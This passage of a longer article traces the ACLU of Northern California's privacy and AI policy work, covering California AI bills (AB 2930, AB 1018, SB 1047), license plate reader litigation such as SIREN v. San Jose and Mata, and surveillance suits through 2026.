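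The supporters included Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and the president of the California NAACP. They answered that the measure would triple the fines for violations involving children's data and give the state a regulator with a guaranteed budget of at least $10 million a year. They also argued that it would stop industry from weakening the law, because the Legislature could amend it only in ways that furthered the law's purposes. This was a serious argument because companies had backed dozens of bills to change the CCPA in 2019. EFF, usually an ally of the ACLU, took no side. About 56 percent of voters approved the measure.

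Proposition 24 also ended companies' guaranteed 30 days to cure most violations, which was half of what SB 561 had set out to do. The new agency cited the proposition's limit on amendments in 2024, when it reminded legislators in comments on a bill about automated decisions that any law conflicting with the proposition's purposes would be void. The ACLU still says that the CCPA and Proposition 24 do not protect Californians well enough, but it has worked with the Attorney General and the agency to get strict regulations and has fought attempts in Congress to override state privacy laws.

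The ACLU also filed a brief in *Liapes v. Facebook*, in which a woman alleged that Facebook's advertising system had kept insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. The ACLU argued that the federal law protecting websites from liability for other people's content should leave room to enforce civil rights laws. In 2023 the California Court of Appeal let her case proceed under the state's civil rights act. The decision matters for AI because it applied an ordinary discrimination law to an algorithm.

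### An agenda for AI

In September 2023 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to study the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images and other material, and to prepare rules for buying and using it. The ACLU of California sent a long comment asking agencies to make decisions about AI openly, to be accountable to the people most affected, and to weigh the evidence on whether a system's risks outweigh its benefits. The ACLU of Northern California's *How Policymakers Can Make Sure AI Protects Civil Rights* summarizes the comment.

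For some uses the ACLU wanted no weighing at all. It said that AI should never make high-stakes decisions in policing, criminal justice or immigration, and it asked the state to prohibit:

- face recognition and other biometric surveillance;
- software that claims to detect emotions;
- "family policing" systems, the ACLU's term for those used in child protection;
- predictive policing, which forecasts where crime will occur or who will commit it;
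- other criminal justice systems that incorporate AI.

Most of these technologies predate generative AI, so the ACLU was using the order to press for a broader policy. The literal wording of the last item could cover software that only transcribes police interviews, though the ACLU said it was concerned about high-stakes decisions.

Under the ACLU's test, a county that wanted software to decide who qualifies for public benefits would have to publish its reasons, show that the software is more accurate or faster than its caseworkers, and weigh that advantage against the harm of wrongly cutting off someone's income. The test's weakness is that much of the evidence may come from the vendor. The program's model surveillance ordinance, under which officials also weigh benefits against costs, has the same weakness.

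*Seeing Through Surveillance*, a report by the ACLU of Northern California, is meant to help officials question such claims. It describes the costs of many surveillance systems and offers a framework for examining new proposals. Officials might need that framework to judge software that sends police patrols where it predicts crime. The ACLU of Northern California explains on its main AI page that AI trained on police data may reproduce the racially targeted enforcement of the war on drugs. If people in two neighborhoods use drugs equally often but police have made twice as many arrests in one, the software sends more patrols there, the patrols make more arrests, and the new data seem to confirm the prediction. A vendor could then truthfully report that the software predicts arrests well, so an official would have to ask whether it also predicts crime.

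Better data might fix some of this, but the ACLU wants prohibitions as well as tests. It argues that even an accurate biometric tracking system gives the government too much power to follow people. That argument is weaker for software that advises child protection workers, where the alternative is human judgment with its own biases. The case for banning that software depends more on whether it makes better decisions than people do.

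The ACLU has separate AI pages for policymakers, companies and the public. On the page for policymakers, it recommends enforcing existing laws against AI systems and passing new ones, and says companies should not build AI by "plundering our personal information". The ACLU of Northern California's page for the public, *How You Can Protect Your Rights in the Age of AI*, names the groups the ACLU considers most at risk, including immigrants, people seeking abortions, Black people, activists and homeless people. It encourages readers to join local ACLU chapters and use the program's toolkit on local surveillance. Much of the AI agenda thus extends the program's earlier work on police technology to new systems.

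### Automated decisions: AB 331 and AB 2930

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote California's main bills on automated decision systems, software that makes or helps make decisions about people. Her 2023 bill, AB 331, would have required companies and agencies to assess these systems for discrimination and let people sue those that used them in violation of the bill. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held it. Capitol Weekly's *AB 331, a lesson for future regulation of automated decision tools* predicted that she would reconsider allowing private lawsuits and give businesses more chance to correct mistakes. ACLU California Action's position on AB 331 is unclear.

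Her next bill, AB 2930, dropped the provision allowing private lawsuits, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2930* (2024) noted that April. Microsoft and Workday, which sells software for managing employees, supported the bill. A coalition that included Oakland Privacy and the service employees' union asked for amendments. EFF opposed it, arguing that a single set of standards could not fit so many kinds of decisions. The committee did not yet list ACLU California Action among the groups that had taken a position.

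By July 2024, ACLU California Action opposed AB 2930. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930* (2024) also lists EFF, Google, and associations of banks, hospitals and insurers as opponents. Consumer Reports, Legal Aid at Work and the Greenlining Institute, which works on racial and economic equity, supported the bill after recent amendments.

That version would have applied, for example, to a large landlord that screens tenants with software. The developer would have had to assess the software for discrimination before offering it and every year afterward. The landlord would have needed its own assessment unless it used the product unmodified and as intended and the developer had done the required work. The landlord would also have had to tell applicants beforehand what the software measured, explain the main reasons for a decision, and let them correct wrong information. An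 applicant could have insisted on another method only if the software alone made the decision and an alternative was technically feasible.

The privacy agency could fine violators up to $10,000, and public prosecutors could seek $25,000 for each violation involving discrimination. Prosecutors would have to give 45 days' notice before suing and could not get an injunction if the company fixed the problem in that time.

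The committee gave no reasons for the ACLU's opposition, so any explanation is an inference. Like the CCPA, the bill barred private lawsuits and gave companies time to cure violations, both of which the ACLU had fought in 2019. But those features were already there in April. Other parts of the bill changed before July:

| Subject | April 2024 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory systems | Prohibited | Prohibited until the developer or user mitigates the risk |
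| Meaning of discrimination | "Unjustified" differences in treatment or impact | "Unlawful" discrimination |
| Public access to assessments | Available, except for trade secrets | Exempt from the public records law |
| Small users exempt from assessments | Fewer than 25 employees | Fewer than 55 employees |
| ACLU California Action | Not listed | Opposed |

All four changes weakened or narrowed the bill, and any of them could have prompted the ACLU to oppose it. Or the ACLU may simply have sent its letter late.

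Another likely reason is that AB 2930 covered software for decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. The bill would have allowed such systems if someone assessed them and dealt with the risks, but the ACLU had told the governor that AI should not make high-stakes decisions in criminal justice at all. The ACLU had opposed face recognition bills on the similar ground that weak rules would legitimize a technology it wanted to ban.

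CalMatters' *AB 2930* reproduces a concern from Senate Appropriations Committee staff that the bill might permit discrimination that existing law forbids, because it would let a company keep using a system after "mitigating" the risk by its own standards. The bill said that it left other civil rights laws in force, which answers much of this concern, but a company could still have pointed to its assessment as evidence that it had acted responsibly.

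Senator Thomas Umberg had the bill moved to the inactive file on August 31, 2024, which ended it without a final Senate vote. The ACLU's opposition may have made it easier for Democrats to drop the bill, but other pressures were stronger. Several large industries wanted exemptions, and the Appropriations staff estimated that compliance could cost local agencies billions of dollars in total. Bauer-Kahan tried again in 2025 with AB 1018.

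### SB 1047 and catastrophic risks

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, also from 2024, as aimed at AI models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and use more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that no known model had then reached. The bill covered "critical harms", such as mass casualties from biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage, and comparable harm from a model acting on its own.

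Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The developer would then have had to assess the model before release and withhold it if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance from 2028.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored SB 1047. ACLU California Action was not among the supporters or opponents that the committee listed on June 18, 2024, though it may have taken a position later that summer.

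The program's AI pages focus on surveillance, the collection of personal data, secrecy, errors and discrimination, all of which affect people now. This is a natural place for a civil liberties organization to start, because its lawyers know the relevant laws and can point to people whom police have wrongly arrested. The ACLU also tends to favor regulating particular uses of AI, such as face recognition by police, whereas SB 1047 regulated the most powerful models whatever their use. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting in part that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings or for critical decisions. The ACLU's approach would have met that objection, but it would do little about a model that becomes dangerous before anyone puts it to a prohibited use.

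The two agendas can coexist and partly overlap. SB 1047 would have protected whistleblowers and required independent audits, and both could also help expose a discriminatory system. EFF and Oakland Privacy, two of the program's regular allies, were willing to support the bill if Wiener amended it.

One provision fell within the program's field. Companies renting out enough computing power to train a covered model would have had to identify the customer and record the customer's payment method and internet addresses. They would have had to keep these records for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request. The rule would have affected few customers, most of them large companies, which may be why it drew little attention from privacy advocates.

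## New leadership, new lawsuits and the bills of 2025 and 2026

### Ozer's departure and a new name

After more than 20 years at the ACLU, Ozer moved in mid-2025 to UC Law San Francisco to start its Center for Constitutional Democracy. While there, she joined the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency, the regulator created by Proposition 24. In *California privacy agency appoints surveillance expert to board*, Smalley writes that a strong supporter of civil liberties could significantly affect the work of the five-member board. In June 2026 Ozer succeeded Cindy Cohn as executive director of EFF, according to FOSS Force's *Nicole Ozer Becomes EFF's Executive Director as Cohn Returns to the Courtroom* (2026). EFF sponsored the RFID and reader privacy bills with the ACLU and is often its partner in court. It is unclear whether Ozer kept her seat on the agency's board after joining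 EFF.

The program she built seems to have lost its separate name. Cagle still used the old name in January 2025, but that fall the ACLU of Northern California's newsletter, *ACLU News* (2025), listed him and Snow under a "Democracy, Speech, and Technology Project", which Angélica Salceda directs. The affiliate has probably merged its technology program with its work on voting rights, open government and free speech, though the evidence is staff titles, not an announcement.

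Salceda's background is in immigrants' rights, economic justice and voting rights. Her staff biography, ACLU of Northern California's *Angélica Salceda*, says her team works on voting, open government and free speech. It does not mention surveillance or AI, perhaps because it predates the merger. The project's senior attorneys on technology include Cagle, Snow and Nick Hidalgo, a former deputy attorney general who handles much of the work on license plate readers.

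### Local data in federal hands

*California's Surveillance Systems Have Once Again Become a Major Liability* (Ozer and Cagle, 2025) appeared two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office and set out the argument behind much of what followed. Cities and counties collect detailed records of where people go and whom they associate with, and they share some of these records, for example through the state's six "fusion centers", where agencies pool intelligence. Once the records exist, a federal government with other aims can get hold of them. Cameras that a city bought to catch car thieves may therefore help ICE find people, even if the city refuses to help with deportations.

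Ozer and Cagle wanted officials to collect less data and to enforce the laws California already had. One was SB 34, a 2015 law on license plate readers that the ACLU of Northern California helped pass. It bars California agencies from sharing drivers' locations with federal or out-of-state agencies. The affiliate sued the Marin County sheriff in 2021 for sharing such data with ICE and others, and the sheriff agreed to stop.

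The article also says flatly that decades of growing surveillance have not made Californians safer. That claim is hard to prove for so many technologies at once, and the argument does not depend on it. A city council can believe that cameras help solve some crimes and still worry about who else will use the footage.

A better reply to Ozer and Cagle is that cities can keep the cameras and obey SB 34, but San Francisco's experience suggests that doing both is difficult. From August 2024 to February 2025, the city's police reportedly let outside agencies run 1.6 million illegal searches of its license plate database. At least 19 were marked as related to ICE, a tiny share, but that count misses any ICE-related search whose stated reason was vague or false. In September 2025 the ACLU of Northern California and EFF filed a public records request for proof that the sharing had ended.

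In February 2025 ACLU California Action also held a briefing for legislators on how gaps in digital privacy law expose people to attacks on their civil rights. Its *Legislative Briefing on Government Surveillance and Civil Rights in California* (2025) lists panelists from EFF, the Brennan Center for Justice and the racial justice group Catalyst California. An ACLU attorney from Southern California moderated the panel.

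The Northern California affiliate's 2014 model ordinance let a council approve license plate readers after a hearing. By 2026 the affiliate was calling for the removal of cameras supplied by Flock Safety, as well as for oversight. Flock, based in Atlanta, supplies many police departments. The affiliate promotes its new toolkit, "Get Flock Cameras Out of Your Community", alongside an episode of its podcast *MAKE the CASE* (2026).

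### *SIREN v. San Jose*

San Jose has nearly 500 Flock cameras, one of the larger networks in California. On November 18, 2025, the ACLU of Northern California and EFF sued the city, its police chief and its mayor in state court on behalf of two nonprofits, the Services, Immigrant Rights and Education Network (SIREN) and the California branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR). According to the ACLU of Northern California's *SIREN, et al. v. City of San Jose, et al*, the police collected millions of records a month and kept them for a year. Officers from San Jose and elsewhere in the state could look up a car's past movements without asking a judge.

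The plaintiffs asked the court to rule that searching the database without a warrant violates the California Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches and its right to privacy, and to order the city to stop such searches. They did not ask for the cameras to be removed. The ACLU's San Diego affiliate is seeking removal, along with an end to San Diego's contracts, in a separate suit described in Daylight San Diego's *ACLU and PANA sue to end Flock surveillance in San Diego* (2026).

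San Jose responded in January 2026 with a demurrer, a request to dismiss a case because the plaintiffs would lose even if everything they alleged were true. While the request was pending, the city council voted unanimously on March 10 for new limits on the system, including cutting the time police keep the data from a year to 30 days. SIREN and CAIR acknowledged the change but said it left the warrantless searches in place.

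Judge Jeffrey El-Hajj issued a tentative ruling for the city in August and dismissed the suit on October 2, 2026. He relied on a state appeals court's 2024 decision about surveillance cameras in San Diego, KQED reported in *South Bay Judge Rules San José's Flock Cameras Don't Invade Privacy*. That court had found that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets, according to *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case* (Menconi, 2026). California trial judges must follow published appellate decisions, so El-Hajj had limited room to rule otherwise unless he thought the two camera systems were fundamentally different.

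Writing for EFF, Nishar and Crocker (2026) said in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* that the judge had ignored US Supreme Court decisions on how much police learn by combining records over time, including the June 2026 ruling on phone location data. The city had compared its network to standard surveillance cameras. But combined records can reveal where a car has been on other days, which a bystander who sees it pass could not know.

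The comparison with phones has limits too. A phone can reveal its owner's location almost continuously, even indoors, whereas a plate reader records a car only when it passes a fixed point. With the shorter retention period, the plaintiffs also lose their most striking fact, the year of stored movements. But 30 days of records from 500 cameras can still show where someone works, worships or sees a doctor.

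The plaintiffs are appealing, according to Cedar News' *Civil liberties groups appeal San Jose ALPR court loss* (2026). San Jose faces a separate federal lawsuit over the cameras.

### Who can sue over a license plate scan

*Mata v. Digital Recognition Network* concerns a private company's scans and depends on SB 34, not the constitution. SB 34 requires operators of license plate readers to publish a privacy policy, and it lets a person "harmed by a violation" sue for at least $2,500. On July 20, 2026, the California Court of Appeal ruled for the company. According to California Courts Newsroom's *Plaintiffs Must Show Actual Harm Under California's License Plate Scanner Law* (2026), the panel unanimously held that a "subjective belief" that a company has invaded one's privacy is not enough.

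Some plaintiffs can still sue after the decision. According to Coblentz Patch Duffy & Bass' *California Court Clarifies Standing Under the State's ALPR Law* (2026), plaintiffs must prove some harm apart from the violation itself if the company has a written policy. *Bartholomew v. Parking Concepts*, another appellate decision issued shortly before, held that having no policy at all was a harm, because drivers have a right to know who is collecting their data. A company could fend off many lawsuits by publishing a policy, even if it then broke other parts of the law.

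On September 10, 2026, the ACLU's Northern California and San Diego foundations and EFF asked the California Supreme Court to take the case. *ACLU California and EFF Ask California Supreme Court to Recognize the Harm* (King, 2026) summarizes their argument that the Legislature passed SB 34 to protect people from mass collection of their movements, so the collection is the harm. The word "harmed" in the statute is a problem for this argument, since it must exclude somebody. But few drivers could prove a more concrete injury, because they do not learn who has looked up their car. If the ruling stands, public agencies will have to do most of the enforcement, as they do under the CCPA. Whether the court has agreed to hear *Mata* is unconfirmed.

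### Surveillance at home

Two other suits rely on the state constitution's protections in and around the home, where they are strongest. By January 2026 the ACLU of Northern California had sued Equity Residential, one of the country's largest corporate landlords, and SmartRent, which supplies "smart home" equipment for rental buildings. The plaintiffs are three current and former tenants and the San Francisco Tenants Union.

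According to the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU News* (2026), the complaint says tenants had to accept digital locks, thermostat monitors, Wi-Fi hubs and leak sensors. The locks and sensors can show when people come and go. The complaint also alleges that AI tools built for landlords find patterns in this information, and that landlords could use them to push out tenants who cost too much to keep.

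The ACLU wants the court to rule that a landlord cannot make tenants give up their constitutional right to privacy as a condition of renting. It is directly challenging the idea, which Ozer criticized in *Hill v. NCAA*, that people who dislike a company's practices can go elsewhere. San Francisco's rents make that unrealistic for many tenants. The profiling claim is less secure because the ACLU says only that the defendants "appear to be" using the data for profiling, and it will probably need their internal records to prove it. The claim about forced installation does not depend on that proof. The case was still at an early stage in 2026, with no reported ruling on the privacy claim.

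The other suit, filed in June 2025, challenges Sonoma County's use of drones to look for building and zoning violations. The county began the flights in 2019 to find illegal cannabis farms in remote places. Inspectors have since flown more than 700 missions, most near Santa Rosa, and have cited people for violations such as unpermitted sheds. In 2023, 70 percent of the flights looking for cannabis found no alleged violation.

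One of the three plaintiffs, Nicola Schmitz, is deaf and did not hear the county's drone over her farm. She learned about it only when she asked about a violation notice she had received. The ACLU argues that forty years ago the California Supreme Court barred warrantless surveillance of homes from airplanes, and that drones fly lower and capture more. This case is easier than San Jose's because the precedent favors the plaintiffs.

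### A customs summons for a critic's data

State law offers little protection when the federal government demands data, because CalECPA binds only state and local agencies. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began sending technology companies hundreds of administrative subpoenas, which no judge reviews, to identify people who criticized or tracked ICE online. The ACLU of Northern California went to court for an Instagram user who had reposted a video of a Border Patrol agent. DHS withdrew that subpoena and those in two other cases brought by ACLU organizations, so no judge ruled on whether the demands were legal.

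The ACLU of Northern California and the ACLU of the District of Columbia are seeking such a ruling in *Doe v. Mullin*, which they filed in federal court in the Northern District of California. The plaintiff is a Canadian who lives in Canada and has not entered the United States since 2015. In February 2026, shortly after he criticized federal agents' killings of Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, DHS demanded that Google turn over his name and address and information about his physical movements, the websites he visited and the people he communicated with.

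DHS cited a customs enforcement law, but the ACLU argues that the law gives DHS no power to collect this kind of information about a critic. ACLU of Northern California's *Privacy and Technology* explains that the suit asks the court to cancel this demand and to declare that DHS may not use its customs powers to identify and intimidate critics. Without that declaration, DHS could withdraw this demand too and send a similar one the next day. But courts are reluctant to rule on demands that an agency has dropped, and the government may argue that a foreigner abroad has weaker free speech rights. The customs argument avoids the free speech issue because it depends on what Congress authorized, not on who the target is. The case was pending in May 2026.

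### Hiring tests and the privacy agency's rules

The ACLU challenged a private use of automated decisions in a complaint about Criteria Corporation, which sells tests for screening job applicants. The complaint raises concerns that the tests discriminate by disability, race and sex. The Northern California affiliate features the complaint on its privacy page but identifies the filer in the headline only as the "ACLU". The national organization may well have filed it, since it filed a similar complaint with the Federal Trade Commission in 2024 about hiring tests from the consulting firm Aon.

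The affiliate's own role is clearer in the fight over the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decisions. In June 2025 it and its allies wrote to the agency to object to a weakened draft. They had three complaints:

- The draft defined automated decision-making more narrowly, so fewer people would get notice and a chance to opt out.
- It no longer covered criminal justice decisions, such as those on bail, sentencing and parole.
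- It dropped a ban on processing personal information when the risks to consumers outweigh the benefits.

The agency finished the rules that September without restoring what the letter had asked for. The ACLU wants to ban AI from high-stakes criminal justice decisions altogether, but its complaint about criminal justice still made sense, because notice and a right to opt out would have given defendants some protection in the meantime.

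### SB 690 and the wiretapping law

In 2025 businesses also tried to narrow the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967, which forbids wiretapping and recording confidential conversations without everyone's consent. The law lets people sue for $5,000 per violation, and lawyers have used it against websites whose chat windows and tracking software send visitors' messages or browsing data to other companies.

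SB 690, by State Senator Anna Caballero, a Democrat from Merced, would have exempted anything done for a "commercial business purpose". The bill defined that term by reference to the CCPA and included any processing of personal information that consumers can opt out of under that law. A clothing store whose website let an advertising company record what visitors typed could have cited its opt-out link as a defense.

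Supporters of the bill said that law firms were using a law from the era of telephone wiretaps to extract settlements from small businesses for ordinary website tools. Damages of $5,000 per violation do make it risky to fight even a weak claim. ACLU California Action, EFF and other privacy and consumer groups jointly opposed the bill because they said it would excuse nearly all commercial surveillance, including the collection of data that could later reach immigration agents or prosecutors in states that ban abortion.

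The opponents had the better argument about the bill's breadth. Across most of the internet, SB 690 would have replaced the prior-consent rule with the CCPA's opt-outs and limits on lawsuits. The ACLU had tried and failed to change those provisions in 2019. Lower damages or a narrow exception for routine analytics would have dealt with the abusive lawsuits.

The Senate nevertheless passed the bill unanimously in June 2025, after Caballero removed a provision that would have applied it to pending cases. It then stalled in the Assembly until 2026, when a version passed. How much of the original exemption that version kept is unconfirmed.

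### AB 1018 and the other AI bills

AB 1018 was Bauer-Kahan's third attempt to regulate automated decision systems, after AB 331 and AB 2930. It covered important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. The developer of a program that ranks job applicants would have had to test how well the program works and whether it treats groups differently, share the results with employers who use it, and submit to outside audits.

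The employer would have had to tell applicants about the software beforehand and let them opt out of it. After a decision, applicants could have corrected wrong information and appealed. Large users would also have faced outside audits, which would have addressed a weakness of AB 2930, a bill that had mostly relied on companies to assess themselves.

Technology companies, business associations and hospitals said AB 1018's definitions were so broad that they would cover routine software, that audits and appeals would cost too much, and that the bill overlapped with the privacy agency's new rules. The cost objection also applied to public agencies, because many of them use such software to process benefits. The Assembly passed the bill in June 2025, but in September Bauer-Kahan postponed the Senate vote until 2026. The bill's final outcome is unconfirmed.

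ACLU California Action was not listed as a supporter or opponent of the new bill in September 2025. California Civil Liberties Advocacy, which was listed, is a different group. The ACLU had opposed AB 2930 the year before, so its absence could mean that it found the new bill less objectionable or that it was busy with other bills.

ACLU California Action did not sponsor the year's other prominent AI bills either. SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. He vetoed SB 7, a union-backed bill that would have required human review when employers use software to discipline or fire workers. ACLU California Action's positions on both are unclear. In its review of 2025, the organization mentions neither, but says it fought a bill to allow the use of weaponized robots against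 people, which stalled.

None of the four key bills that the organization announced for 2026 dealt with AI either. They covered police cooperation in federal operations, the immigration consequences of plea deals, housing, and taxpayers' right to sue the state. The police bill, SB 1105, comes closest to the technology agenda because it would stop California police from investigating people for documenting ICE's conduct. The organization may have written letters on other bills, but the list suggests that it did not put most of its effort into AI legislation.

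The staff has also changed. Cramer-Mowder, who handled privacy and technology bills for years, is not on the staff list in ACLU California Action's *About Us*. Alicia Benavidez directs legislative affairs. The two advocates in CalMatters' latest hearing entries have also spoken on other issues. Rodriguez spoke twice on AB 715, a bill about antisemitism in schools that the ACLU opposed as a threat to free speech, and Parampathu spoke on military protective orders.
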